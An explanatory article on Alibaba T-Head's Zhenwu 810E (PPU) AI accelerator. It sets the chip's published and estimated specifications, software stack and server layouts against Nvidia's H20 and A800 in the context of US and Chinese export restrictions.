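# Alibaba's Zhenwu 810E (the T-Head PPU) as a Chinese substitute for the Nvidia H20

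## From T-Head's early chips to the television broadcast of September 2025

The Zhenwu 810E is an AI accelerator, a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks. T-Head, the chip subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, designed it, and Alibaba Cloud runs it in its data centres. T-Head called the chip the PPU until 29 January 2026, when it listed the chip on its website as the Zhenwu 810E. The chip was already well known in China by then. On 16 September 2025 the state broadcaster, China Central Television (CCTV), had shown a table comparing the PPU with the H20, a processor the American company Nvidia makes for China under US export rules. The press has since treated the PPU as a possible substitute for the H20, at a time when Washington and Beijing both restricted Nvidia's sales in China.

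### What the figures of an accelerator measure

Data centres buy accelerators as cards, boards that each carry one AI chip and its memory. Four quantities matter most in comparing them.

Arithmetic speed is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions (TFLOPS) or quadrillions (petaflops). The figure means little without the number format, because a chip can often multiply 8-bit numbers (INT8 or FP8) about twice as fast as 16-bit ones (BF16), with some loss of precision. *AI Accelerator Survey and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2021) found that INT8 had become the default format for running models in data centres, though some chips offered 16-bit formats for the same work. Vendors usually publish peak speeds, which a chip reaches only when all its arithmetic units are busy.

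Memory capacity determines how large a model can fit on a card. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes (GB) at one byte per parameter and 140 GB at two. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip reads that memory. Large accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. HBM3 is a faster generation than HBM2e. The speed of the links between cards matters when a model or job is too big for one card. Nvidia calls its link NVLink, and T-Head calls its link the Inter-Chip Network (ICN).

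Training, which sets a model's parameters, and inference, which runs the finished model, use these resources in different proportions. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again. On a card with a bandwidth of 2,000 GB a second, one pass over the 70 GB model's parameters takes 35 milliseconds, so a single user gets at most about 28 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. Many users can share each pass, but every open conversation takes up additional memory, and memory capacity then becomes the limit. Arithmetic speed matters more when the chip reads a long prompt, because it can process the prompt's tokens in parallel.

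Training processes text in large batches, so each parameter is used in many multiplications every time it is read from memory, and arithmetic speed usually limits how fast training runs. A card with slow arithmetic and fast memory can therefore run a chatbot well but be a poor choice for training one. Training also needs far more memory per parameter. A common method stores about 16 bytes for each, covering the parameter itself, corrections and running averages, which comes to about 1,120 GB for the same model before any working data. The job has to run on many cards, so they exchange corrections over the links at every step.

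### T-Head before the PPU became public

Alibaba founded T-Head in September 2018, according to a Bloomberg report cited in TrendForce's *Alibaba Chip Unit T-Head Reportedly Eyes Spinoff & IPO* (2026). It formed the subsidiary by combining Hangzhou C-Sky Microsystems, an embedded processor developer it had bought, with the chip team of its research institute, the DAMO Academy, according to Caixin's *Alibaba’s New Processor Shows Applications Are Key to AI Chip Success* (2026). T-Head's Chinese name, Pingtouge, means honey badger.

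T-Head's first AI chip was the Hanguang 800, which Alibaba (2019) announced on 25 September 2019. The chip did inference only, and Alibaba used it for product search, translation, recommendations and advertising on its shopping sites. In testing, Alibaba reported a peak of 78,563 images a second on ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. It also said that merchants uploaded about a billion product images a day to its site Taobao, and that the chip had cut the time needed to categorise them from an hour to five minutes. Nobody outside Alibaba had checked these figures when it published them, but they described named tasks that the chip had performed.

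T-Head also designed general processors and a storage controller in these years. According to Caixin's *Alibaba Unveils New AI Chip to Rival Nvidia’s China Offerings* (2026), it began work on a more flexible AI chip in 2020 and finished its research and trials in real applications in early 2023. This chip, the PPU, was meant for training as well as inference. PPU usually stands for "parallel processing unit", though Caixin expands it as "processing power unit". Mujtaba's *Alibaba Targets NVIDIA’s Hopper With Zhenwu M890 AI Chip* reproduces T-Head's own roadmap, which dates the 810E to the second quarter of 2024. If the roadmap is right, the chip was more than a year old when television viewers first saw its name in September 2025, and T-Head waited almost two years before listing it.

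### How export rules shaped the A800 and the H20

The US government has barred Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to Chinese companies since 2022, and Nvidia has designed a new product for China each time the rules tightened. The first rules, issued in October 2022, restricted chips that met both of two thresholds, one for computing speed and one for the speed of links to other chips. Nvidia's A100 met both, so the company made the A800, essentially an A100 with the same computing speed but with its links slowed from 600 to 400 GB a second, below the second threshold.

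In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped its test of link speed and judged chips by their arithmetic performance, in total and relative to chip area. The A800, which Nvidia had made exportable to China by slowing its links, no longer qualified. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was from the newer Hopper generation and had much less arithmetic speed, but it kept large, fast memory and fast links. *Alibaba Develops New AI Inference Chip* (Sophia, 2025) describes the H20 as the most powerful AI processor Nvidia could then sell in China, with less computing power than the company's H100. Both the A800 and the H20 later appeared beside the PPU on television.

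### The H20 between two governments in 2025

In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for exports of the H20 to China, which in practice stopped them. It let sales resume in July. The arrangement came to include paying Washington 15% of H20 revenue, as Cryptopolitan's *Alibaba lands China Unicom as flagship client for its AI chips* (2025) notes. One American argument for granting licences was that Chinese companies should stay dependent on US chips.

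Soon after the reopening, Chinese authorities raised the risk of information leaks and of "backdoors" that might allow remote access to the H20. By the end of August, large buyers, including Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba, had been advised to suspend their orders, according to *Alibaba develops new AI chip as China seeks to cut reliance on Nvidia* (Goreja, 2025). Nvidia denied building tracking functions into its chips. The buyers seem to have remained interested, as Cryptopolitan cites a September Reuters report that all three companies were still waiting to hear whether Nvidia would process their H20 orders.

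The July decision had changed little for Nvidia by then. In its latest quarter, the company reported $2.8 billion of sales to customers with billing addresses in China, down from $3.7 billion a year earlier, and none of it came from the H20 (Gordon, 2025, *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges as Beijing tries to push homegrown AI chips*). Its finance chief thought Chinese sales could reach $5 billion if the company had permission to sell the chip.

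Nvidia suffered two further setbacks in the week of the CCTV broadcast. On Monday 15 September, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the anti-monopoly law by breaching conditions of its 2020 purchase of the networking company Mellanox. On Wednesday 17 September, the Financial Times reported, from unnamed sources, that the Cyberspace Administration of China had asked leading technology companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D. Nvidia had launched this chip only in July, as its latest product to comply with US rules. Demand was already weak, and buyers had complained to Reuters that the chip cost about $7,000 and performed worse than an older Nvidia card available on the black market.

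### The August report of a new Alibaba chip

Alibaba was one of Nvidia's largest customers and also owned a designer of competing chips. On 29 August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Alibaba was testing a new AI chip it had developed. A Chinese company manufactured the chip, which could handle a wider range of inference tasks than Alibaba's older ones. The Journal also described it as compatible with Nvidia's software, which would let engineers reuse programs they had written for Nvidia's cards. Cryptopolitan's retelling adds that the chip could run DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen models.

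Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. On an earnings call that month, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, had mentioned only "backup plans" for securing chips. The Journal's report did not compare the two chips' speeds, but TrendForce already presented them as comparable in its headline, *Alibaba Reportedly Unveils AI Chip Rivaling NVIDIA’s H20*.

Readers have commonly taken the chip in the Journal's August report to be the PPU, but the details do not fully match. The Journal described a chip for inference that was still being tested, whereas T-Head dates the 810E to 2024 and presents it as a chip for training too. A large customer had also signed for thousands of T-Head cards by mid-September. The Journal's sources may have been describing a revised version, or a trial of the existing chip for a new use. Alibaba never clarified this.

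### The CCTV segment of 16 September

The broadcast covered a visit by Premier Li Qiang to a computing centre, not a product launch. Li toured the north-western provinces of Gansu and Qinghai on 15 and 16 September, and in Xining, the capital of Qinghai, he visited the Sanjiangyuan computing centre of China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms operator. The theme was clean energy. Xinhua's *Chinese premier urges union of high-quality development with protection* (2025) reports that he was briefed on green power and computing capacity, and names no chip or chip company. China Comservice's *CCTV’s Xinwen Lianbo Reported! Premier Li Qiang Visited Sanjiangyuan National Big Data Base* (2025), a notice from one of the centre's builders, also focuses on electricity, and attributes the report of the visit to *Xinwen Lianbo*, CCTV's main evening news.

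The camera passed display boards featuring the chips. According to TrendForce's *Alibaba T-Head PPU Lands China Unicom Deal, Reportedly Matches NVIDIA H20 Performance* (2025), which cites EE Times China, one board had a table titled "Comparison of Key Parameters Between Domestic and NV [Nvidia] Cards". The table compared T-Head's PPU, Huawei's Ascend 910B and the 104P from the Shanghai company Biren with Nvidia's A800 and H20. The rows that reporters copied down covered memory type and capacity, the speed of the links between cards, the connection to the host computer and power draw. The PPU matched the H20's 96 GB of memory but used an older type.

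Another board set out China Unicom's contracts with its suppliers. tech360.tv's *Alibaba AI Chip Matches Nvidia H20, Boosting China's Domestic Tech* (2025), a rewrite of a South China Morning Post report, gives the total as 22,832 cards and 3,579 petaflops. 21CTO, in *Alibaba’s PPU Chip Outperforms NVIDIA A800*, has the fullest breakdown:

| Maker of the cards | Servers | Cards | Petaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
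| T-Head (through Alibaba Cloud) | 1,024 | 16,384 | 1,945 |
| MetaX | 512 | 4,096 | 984 |
| Biren | 83 | 1,328 | 450 |
| Zhonghao Xinying | 128 | 1,024 | 200 |

(Zhonghao Xinying's card count is the total minus the other suppliers' cards.) T-Head accounted for 72% of the cards but only 54% of the computing power, with sixteen cards per server. The published accounts do not give the number format used to measure the petaflops, and the suppliers may have used different ones. Further contracts with Tecorigin, Enflame and Moore Threads, for about 2,000 petaflops, were still being planned.

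This was a big order for the site, which broke ground in August 2024 at a cost of 2.77 billion yuan (about $390 million) and should exceed 20,000 petaflops when all four phases are complete. It is less clear how much of the equipment was running in September 2025. The South China Morning Post refers to contracts, while *Major China AI Data Center Built Without Nividia Chips*, a Reuters report by Pan and Goh (2025), says the centre had already "built" the 3,579 petaflops. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba’s AI chip goes head-to-head with Nvidia H20* says China Unicom was deploying all 16,384 cards, and TelecomTV's *As China sidelines Nvidia, Huawei and Alibaba step up* says it was testing the PPU. Since the board apparently listed signed equipment, the cautious reading is that 16,384 cards had been ordered and deliveries were under way.

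Pan and Goh attribute 72% of the chips to T-Head but do not say that these are PPUs. They mention the PPU separately, as a chip that T-Head "has also developed". The South China Morning Post identified the 16,384 cards as PPUs, which is very probably correct, given that the PPU was in the comparison table at the same site.

Other claims that circulated with the footage came from the press. EE Times China reported that the PPU used a domestic manufacturing process, that its components cost 40% less per card than the H20's, and that this let Alibaba Cloud halve its inference prices. The reported contents of the boards include no costs or prices. Alibaba and China Unicom did not immediately answer Reuters' questions. Alibaba's Hong Kong shares closed 5.3% higher the next day.

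Tech360.tv and Tom's Hardware also added the word "benchmark", which was misleading. A benchmark measures how many images or tokens per second a chip produces when it runs a specified model with specified software and settings. Reuther and colleagues treat such results separately from peak figures, and divide the measured speed by the peak to find how much of its nominal speed a chip delivers in use. The table in Xining contained design parameters, which anyone could have copied from data sheets without running the chip. Alibaba had published a ResNet-50 result for the Hanguang 800 in 2019, but the broadcast showed no comparable measurement of the PPU. Tom's Hardware acknowledged that CCTV gave no test method or raw results, and noted that Alibaba had not yet said which AI software the chip could run.

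## What the published figures say about the chip and the H20

When T-Head launched the chip in January 2026, it listed 96 GB of HBM2e memory and a link speed of up to 700 GB a second between cards (Chen, 2026, *T-Head Unveils Specs of Its AI Chip*). These figures match the table that CCTV had filmed four months earlier. Neither the launch coverage nor accounts of the broadcast give the chip's arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth, which largely determine how fast a chip trains and runs models.

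In the table below, "published" marks a figure that T-Head itself released, and "reported" marks one from the press, a research paper or another third party.

| | PPU (Zhenwu 810E) | Nvidia A800 | Nvidia H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 96 GB HBM2e (published) | 80 GB HBM2e (reported) | 96 GB HBM3 (reported) |
| Memory bandwidth | undisclosed | 1.9 TB/s (reported) | 4.0 TB/s (reported) |
| Card-to-card bandwidth | 700 GB/s (published) | 400 GB/s (reported) | 900 GB/s (reported) |
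| Host interface | PCIe 5.0 (reported) | PCIe 4.0 (reported) | PCIe 5.0 (reported) |
| Power | about 400 W (reported) | 300 or 400 W, by version (reported) | 400 W (reported) |
| 16-bit arithmetic speed | undisclosed | 312 TFLOPS (reported) | 148 TFLOPS (reported) |

The memory and link figures for Nvidia's chips come from *国产 AI 芯片 “破局”,央视曝光平头哥、华为追平英伟达,全球算力格局重塑* (2025), an account of the broadcast by the Chinese trade site EEFocus. Caixin compares the host interfaces. PCIe is the standard connection between a card and its host computer, and version 5.0 is twice as fast as 4.0. *Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers* (2026) lists the A800's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. Analysts commonly quote 148 TFLOPS and 4.0 TB/s for the H20.

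Peddie, *Alibaba's T-Head PPU* and 21CTO's account of the broadcast all list the PPU's power as 400 W. Sample screens in Alibaba Cloud's manuals show power limits of 200, 250 and 300 W, but the same manuals show cards with memory ranging from 11 GB to more than 130 GB, so the screens are illustrations rather than specifications.

Subject to that caution, the manuals help explain the link speed. Alibaba Cloud's *PPU-SMI Device Management Tool (v1.5)*, the manual for a program that monitors the cards, lists seven links per card, with each active link running at 50 GB a second. Seven links make 350 GB a second in each direction, or 700 in both directions combined. Nvidia also adds the two directions together, so the 400, 700 and 900 in the table measure the same thing.

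A card cannot always use all of that bandwidth. In the manual's example of an eight-card server, the first card has five of its seven links active, and they connect it directly to only three of the other seven cards. The fastest of these connections uses two links, which carry 100 GB a second each way. Nvidia's eight-card H20 servers route their links through switch chips, so any card can send to any other at full speed. Compared with a server like the manual's example, the H20's lead in communication would be much wider than 900 against 700 GB a second.

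### Estimating the arithmetic speed

One estimate of the chip's performance comes from China Unicom's order for the Xining computing centre, which lists 16,384 cards with a total of 1,945 petaflops, or about 119 TFLOPS a card. The cards were to arrive sixteen to a server, and Alibaba Cloud's *SDK release notes* for the chip describe sixteen-card 810E servers, which strengthens the case that the order was for the PPU. The same calculation gives 240 TFLOPS for MetaX's cards at the site, 339 for Biren's and 195 for Zhonghao Xinying's. T-Head's cards would be the slowest of the four if all the suppliers used the same number format.

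Figures for the PPU's successor, the M890, give another estimate of the 810E's speed. Peddie's *Alibaba’s T-Head builds China’s Nvidia alternative* puts the M890 at 0.6 petaflops (600 TFLOPS) in FP16, a 16-bit format. T-Head said the M890 delivered three times the performance of the 810E, according to KrASIA's *T-Head unveils Zhenwu M890 chip*. Dividing 600 TFLOPS by three gives 200 TFLOPS for the 810E.

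The second estimate is about two-thirds higher than the first. One possible reason is that the China Unicom board's figure is for a format other than 16-bit. If it is for 8-bit operations, the chip's 16-bit speed would be only about 60 TFLOPS, which is very low for a chip that Alibaba uses for training. If it is for TF32, a more precise format that chips usually run at half their 16-bit speed, the 16-bit speed would be nearer 240 TFLOPS.

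T-Head's "three times" is just as imprecise. TrendForce describes it as a gain in "overall performance", and the M890 supports formats from 32 bits down to 4, so T-Head may not have compared 16-bit speeds. The M890 has 50% more memory than the 810E and 14% faster links. If its 16-bit arithmetic is also five times as fast, at 600 TFLOPS against 119, a threefold gain across mixed real workloads would be unsurprising. There may also be more than one version of the PPU. TechNode's *Alibaba’s T-Head unveils self-developed AI chip Zhenwu 810E* (2026) cites industry insiders who said some upgraded versions could surpass Nvidia's A100.

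*Every FLOP Counts* (Ling Team, 2025), a paper from Alibaba's financial technology affiliate Ant Group, offers some evidence for the lower figure. It describes training a language model with 290 billion parameters on five kinds of accelerator, and lists their characteristics but identifies them only as A to E. The last column below compares them with known chips and does not come from the paper.

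| Device | Peak TFLOPS | Memory | Cost per hour | FP8 support | Resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 64 GB | 7 yuan | no | unclear |
| B | 120 | 96 GB | 4.5 yuan | no | PPU |
| C | 312 | 80 GB | 10 yuan | no | A100 or A800 |
| D | 989 | 80 GB | 27.5 yuan | yes | H100 or H800 |
| E | 147 | 96 GB | 5.64 yuan | yes | H20 |

Device B has the PPU's memory capacity and almost exactly the speed implied by the China Unicom order. It also lacks FP8, which Alibaba Cloud's release notes do not list among the formats for the PPU's matrix instructions. The Ling Team listed the devices in descending order of availability, with B second, ahead of all three that resemble Nvidia chips. That ranking would make sense for an affiliated company's chip when Nvidia's were scarce. These similarities suggest that B is the PPU but do not prove it, since another manufacturer's 96 GB card could fit the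 same description.

If B is the PPU, its 120 TFLOPS should be a 16-bit figure, because the speeds listed for C and D are Nvidia's 16-bit peaks for the chips they resemble. The China Unicom board probably used 16-bit figures for T-Head's cards too. On this evidence, about 120 TFLOPS is the better estimate and 200 is an upper estimate. By Ant's figures, an hour on a PPU would then cost 20% less than an hour on an H20. The cost per unit of peak arithmetic would be almost the same, at 0.0375 yuan per TFLOPS-hour for the PPU and 0.0384 for the H20.

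Alibaba has published one measured speed, which is much lower than either estimate. Alibaba Cloud's programming guide, *PPU编程指南 (v1.4)*, includes the output of an unmodified Nvidia demonstration program running on the 810E. The program multiplied two matrices of 8-bit integers, each with 4,096 rows and columns, in 3.46 milliseconds, or 39.75 trillion operations a second. A chip with a 16-bit peak of 119 TFLOPS might be expected to reach about 240 trillion in 8-bit arithmetic, so the program reached perhaps a sixth of the hardware's peak. However, Nvidia wrote the program as a programming example, and the guide recommends a version of Nvidia's matrix library adapted to the PPU for anyone who needs speed, so the result gives little idea of the chip's peak.

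### Estimating the memory bandwidth

HBM bandwidth depends on the number of stacks and the speed of each. The manuals often show a memory clock of 1,800 MHz, for example in the sample screens of Alibaba Cloud's *管理监控工具DCGM(v2.1)*, a manual for a cluster-monitoring tool. HBM transfers data twice per clock cycle, so each data line would carry 3.6 gigabits a second. An HBM2e stack has 1,024 data lines, so it would carry about 461 GB a second.

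Other chips run their stacks more slowly. The A800's five 16 GB stacks provide 1,935 GB a second in total, or 387 per stack. EvoKernel's *昇腾 910B*, an entry in an anonymous database of chip specifications, lists Huawei's Ascend 910B with four HBM2e stacks and 1,600 GB a second in total, or 400 per stack. For the PPU, 387 to 461 GB a second per stack therefore seems reasonable.

The PPU's 96 GB of memory could consist of six 16 GB stacks or four 24 GB stacks. Six stacks would give a bandwidth of 2.3 to 2.8 TB/s, and four would give 1.5 to 1.8 TB/s. Six is more likely, because 16 GB was the usual size of a large HBM2e stack and 24 GB was rare. Intel's Gaudi 2 accelerator is a close precedent, with 96 GB of HBM2e in six stacks and a bandwidth of 2.45 TB/s. Either configuration would give the PPU much less bandwidth than the H20's 4.0 TB/s.

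The difference matters most when a chip is writing an answer for one user, because it has to read the whole model for every token. For the 70 GB model described earlier, this takes 70 ÷ 4,000 of a second at 4.0 TB/s, or 17.5 milliseconds, so the H20 can write at most 57 tokens a second. The same division gives the other rows of this table:

| Card | Memory bandwidth | Time to read 70 GB | Most tokens per second for one user |
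|---|---|---|---|
| PPU with four stacks | 1.5–1.8 TB/s | 38–45 ms | 22–26 |
| PPU with six stacks | 2.3–2.8 TB/s | 25–30 ms | 33–39 |
| A800 | 1.9 TB/s | 36 ms | 28 |
| H20 | 4.0 TB/s | 17.5 ms | 57 |

A PPU with six stacks would take 1.4 to 1.7 times as long per token as an H20. The calculation assumes full nominal bandwidth, which no card reaches in use, so actual times would be longer on both cards.

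### Does the PPU beat the A800?

Several accounts have ranked the PPU above the A800. 21CTO's headline claims it outperforms Nvidia's chip, and insiders quoted in Huanqiu's *阿里自研AI芯片“真武”亮相 “通云哥”黄金三角浮出水面* say that, judging by "key parameters", its overall performance is above the A800's and level with the H20's. The parameters displayed in Xining mostly support ranking the PPU above the A800, since it has 20% more memory, 75% faster links and a newer host interface. 21CTO also counts the PPU's 400 W power draw among the figures that surpass the A800's, although a higher power draw is a disadvantage.

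The claim fails on arithmetic speed, which was not among the rows that reporters copied. The PPU would have 38% of the A800's 312 TFLOPS on the lower estimate and 64% on the higher one. If the PPU matched the A800, the M890, at 600 TFLOPS, would be less than twice as fast as the PPU, but T-Head says it is three times as fast. The comparison on memory bandwidth is uncertain because the PPU would have more than the A800 with six stacks but less with four.

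The PPU's arithmetic is slower than the A800's by enough to notice. Reading a prompt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 10,000-token prompt requires about 1.4 quadrillion operations from a 70-billion-parameter model. At peak 16-bit speed, the A800 would need 4.5 seconds and a 119-TFLOPS PPU nearly 12. In training, where arithmetic is usually the limiting factor, matching the peak speed of one A800 would take between 1.6 and 2.6 PPUs.

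Caixin places the PPU between Nvidia's A800 and H20 on hardware parameters, apparently with the A800 lowest. Link speeds follow that order, but arithmetic speeds do not. The A800 is more than twice as fast as the H20 at 16-bit arithmetic, and the PPU is either between the two or slower than both, depending on the estimate.

### The dispute over "comparable to the H20"

The claim that the PPU is comparable to the H20 comes mainly from unnamed industry insiders, whom TechNode cites. Huanqiu adds that several people in the industry praised the chip's stability and value for money. Peddie writes more cautiously that the card "aims for parity". Tom's Hardware attributes the claim of matching the H20 to T-Head itself and describes the chart shown on television as "implying performance parity".

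Memory capacity is the best argument for the comparison. After loading the 70 GB model, the PPU and the H20 each have 26 GB left for users' conversations, while the A800 has only 10 GB. A sixteen-card PPU server holds 1,536 GB, enough for all 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek's R1 model at two bytes each (1,342 GB), and Alibaba Cloud's release notes discuss running it this way on a single machine. The PPU's links are nominally 78% as fast as the H20's, and the two cards draw similar power. The H20's arithmetic is slow enough that a PPU at 119 TFLOPS would be only 20% behind it, and one at 200 TFLOPS would be ahead.

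However, the PPU's memory is an older type and probably has between 58% and 69% of the H20's bandwidth, even with six stacks. Memory bandwidth is the H20's main strength and the reason Chinese companies wanted it for inference despite its slow arithmetic. The H20 also supports FP8, the format DeepSeek released R1 in, while PPU users have to convert FP8 models to another format.

The PPU's slower memory matters less when more people share a card. With one user, the H20 is clearly faster. With 64 users in short conversations, each step produces 64 tokens and requires about 9 trillion operations. At peak 16-bit speed, that takes 61 milliseconds on the H20, 75 on a 119-TFLOPS PPU and 45 on a 200-TFLOPS PPU. Reading all 96 GB of memory would take 24 milliseconds on the H20 and at most 41 on a six-stack PPU, so arithmetic would limit the speed in every case. A busy cloud service, which groups many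 users together, would therefore see a much smaller gap between the chips than a single user would, and the PPU would be faster if the 200-TFLOPS estimate is right.

These calculations use peak figures, and the ranking can easily change if software reaches a larger share of one chip's peak performance than of the other's. A benchmark of both cards running the same model with different numbers of users would settle the question, but nobody outside Alibaba seems to have published one.

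## The January 2026 launch, the software and use in Alibaba Cloud

T-Head added the Zhenwu 810E to its website on the morning of 29 January 2026, a week after Bloomberg reported that Alibaba would support a stock market listing for the subsidiary. Geopolitechs' *Zhenwu AI chip and Alibaba's three-pillar AI stack* explains that Zhenwu is a guardian deity of Daoism. The product page listed AI training, AI inference and autonomous driving as the chip's uses, and described the architecture, the links between cards and the software as T-Head's own work.

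### What Alibaba said about the chip's use

Alibaba told Chen that it already used the 810E to train and run Qwen, its family of language models. It did not say which Qwen models it had trained on the chip or what share of the work ran on it. "Training" could mean anything from adjusting a finished model to training a large one from scratch. Geopolitechs accepts that Alibaba was using the chip for Qwen, but still treats a Qwen model trained partly or fully on PPUs as a future prospect.

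A cluster of 10,000 Zhenwu 810E cards could train a model as large as Qwen3-235B-A22B, Alibaba's biggest open model of spring 2025. That model uses 22 billion parameters for each token, and Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, or 4.75 × 10²⁴ in all. At 119 TFLOPS each, the lower estimate of the chip's speed, the cards have a combined peak of 1.19 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. If the software reached a third of that peak, training would take about four and a half months, which is slow but feasible. Alibaba says it has clusters of this size.

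Chinese reports describe several "ten-thousand-card clusters" in Alibaba Cloud. TechNode reports 10,000 cards per cluster, and Caixin reports more than 10,000 chips in each. TrendForce's *Alibaba T-Head Unveils New AI Chip Said to Match NVIDIA H20* (2026) overstates the size by translating the phrase as clusters of "tens of thousands of chips". With sixteen cards per server, 10,000 cards fill 625 servers.

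According to the launch reports, the chip also had more than 400 customers, including the electricity company State Grid, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the electric car maker XPeng and the social media company Weibo. T-Head mainly delivers its computing power through Alibaba's cloud, according to a Jiemian News report that TrendForce cites, so most of these customers probably rent cards rather than own them. The chip's driver can also divide one card into as many as eight parts, so a customer might be using thousands of cards or a fraction of one, and little can be inferred about volume from the number of customers.

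Alibaba appears to be the only source for the statements about Qwen, the clusters and the customer count. Huanqiu introduces the clusters and customers with "reportedly", and none of the launch reports quotes a customer. The China Unicom order is better evidence of outside demand because the buyer displayed it at its own site.

In September 2026, T-Head put its total number of customers at over 650. According to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, XPeng moved models from a GPU platform to a Zhenwu cluster in the cloud, where it trains driving software, and then used T-Head's analysis tools to find what was slowing the training. Ant Group had adapted the leading models to run on the 810E and its successor, but was still working on efficiency. These accounts also come from T-Head's presentation, but they describe particular jobs, and XPeng's is a training job.

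### How a program written for Nvidia runs on the PPU

CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, includes an extended version of C++ for writing kernels (the small programs that run on the chip), functions for controlling the chip, and libraries of ready-made kernels. Most AI developers write in Python using a framework such as PyTorch, which calls CUDA for them. T-Head therefore had to supply a replacement for each part of CUDA that the frameworks call. Alibaba Cloud documents these replacements in its release notes for the software development kit (SDK):

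| Task | Nvidia's software | T-Head's replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling the chip and its memory | CUDA runtime and driver | CUDA SDK Wrapper and HGGC |
| Compiling kernels | nvcc | A compiler based on Clang/LLVM |
| Matrix arithmetic | cuBLAS | acblas |
| Neural network operations | cuDNN | acdnn |
| Communication between cards | NCCL | PCCL |
| Monitoring cards | nvidia-smi | ppu-smi |

When a PyTorch program multiplies two matrices, PyTorch first calls a CUDA function to allocate memory on the card. The wrapper's function of the same name passes the request to HGGC, T-Head's runtime, which passes it to the driver. PyTorch then calls the matrix library, and acblas does the multiplication with kernels written for the PPU. If the job is spread over several cards, PCCL adds up or exchanges their results. PCCL accepts most NCCL commands and settings. The developer's Python code can stay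 the same.

This compatibility applies only to source code. A PPU cannot execute the instructions that Nvidia's compiler produces, so every kernel has to be recompiled with T-Head's compiler. T-Head has done this for PyTorch and other common packages, and users install its versions. A company with its own CUDA kernels has to recompile them. If a company bought a library only in compiled form, it has to wait for the supplier to recompile it. The Wall Street Journal's description of Alibaba's new chip as compatible with Nvidia's software, if it referred to the PPU, was correct only for source code.

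Some source code also needs changes. Many CUDA developers use PTX, an intermediate language between C++ and the chip's own instructions. T-Head's compiler accepts many PTX instructions inside a program but never produces PTX files, so a build process that relies on those files will fail. The compiler also rejects kernels that launch other kernels. The matrix library does not handle complex numbers, which matter in physics and signal processing but rarely in language models. Alibaba Cloud says the compatibility is mainly for deep learning.

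Developers tune important kernels to a chip's memory and matrix units, so a kernel tuned for an Nvidia A100 may compile correctly for the PPU but run slowly. Alibaba Cloud recommends rewriting important kernels with the PPU's own matrix instructions, because the standard CUDA ones may be slower. This is one likely reason Nvidia's demonstration program, which ran unchanged on the 810E, reached only about a sixth of the chip's estimated peak.

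T-Head later claimed that customers could move existing applications in about seven days without rewriting code, according to 快科技's *平头哥正面硬刚CUDA！真武AI芯片软件栈全面开源* (2026). That seems plausible for a company running a popular model in a supported framework. It is much less likely for one with many custom kernels, where tuning performance may take longer than getting the program to run. QbitAI similarly says customers would struggle to accept a migrated model that kept only 30–40% of its former efficiency.

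T-Head also ran the frameworks' own test suites on the PPU. With version 1.5 of the SDK, PyTorch 2.6 passed 97.4% of its tests in one listing and 95.8% in another, and vLLM 0.7.3, a widely used program for serving language models, passed 90.6%. SGLang 0.4.3, which does the same job as vLLM, passed 85.4% on the PPU and 85.3% on an Nvidia A800, so many failures must come from the tests or the framework. The tests check whether functions work and do not measure speed.

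### Eight-card and sixteen-card servers

Alibaba Cloud supports servers with eight or sixteen 810E cards, joined by T-Head's ICN links. Each card has seven links, exactly enough to connect it directly to every other card in an eight-card server (28 links in total), although the example in Alibaba's device manual has a sparser layout.

The server's sixteen cards cannot all be connected directly, because each would need fifteen links and has only seven. The cards can form 56 direct links among 120 pairs, so at least 64 pairs must communicate through another card or the host computer, which adds delay and takes up capacity that other cards may need. The designer also has to choose which pairs to link. Connecting all the cards within each half of the server would use every link and leave none between the halves.

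The order of the cards matters because of how software divides a model. A common method, tensor parallelism, splits each large matrix across two, four, eight or more cards, which must combine their results several times in every layer. Software usually forms these groups from consecutive card numbers. If cards 0 to 3 are directly linked to each other, a group of four works well. If card 2 can reach card 0 only through another card, the slower connection delays the whole group.

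Alibaba has dealt with this partly in software and left the rest to users. In version 1.4 of the SDK, T-Head renumbered the cards in sixteen-card servers to speed up communication, according to Alibaba Cloud's *SDK release note*. The change slowed some operations between servers, which version 1.4.1 corrected. Version 1.5 added DeviceOrderSearch, a tool that finds the best card order for a training job based on how the user has divided the model. Alibaba Cloud's *ACCL-P best practices*, a guide to communication between cards, still tells users of sixteen-card machines to set the order themselves for the best performance. The switch chips in Nvidia's eight-card servers make such ordering unnecessary.

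### DeepSeek-R1 on one server

The sixteen-card server's memory limits what it can do. In BF16, for example, DeepSeek-R1's parameters take up about 1,342 GB of the server's 1,536 GB, leaving only about 194 GB, or 12 GB per card.

The server needs this space for its working data and for the cache of earlier tokens, which saves the model from processing the whole conversation again for each new word. R1's compressed cache holds 576 values per token in each of 61 layers, or about 70 kilobytes per token at two bytes per value. When vLLM splits R1 across cards by tensor parallelism, every card stores its own copy of this cache, so the space on a single card limits how many tokens the server can cache.

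By default, vLLM has also used only 90% of a card's memory, to leave a safety margin. That is 86.4 GB on a PPU, of which R1's parameters occupy about 84 GB. The remaining 2.5 GB can hold about 35,000 tokens, or eight conversations of 4,000 tokens each, if no other working data needs the space. Users can reduce the margin but then risk running out of memory.

Storing each parameter as an 8-bit integer (INT8) halves the model to about 671 GB:

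| | R1 in BF16 | R1 in INT8 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters per card | 84 GB | 42 GB |
| Left for cache at vLLM's default | 2.5 GB | 44.5 GB |
| Tokens in cache, at most | about 35,000 | about 630,000 |
| Conversations of 4,000 tokens | 8 | about 158 |

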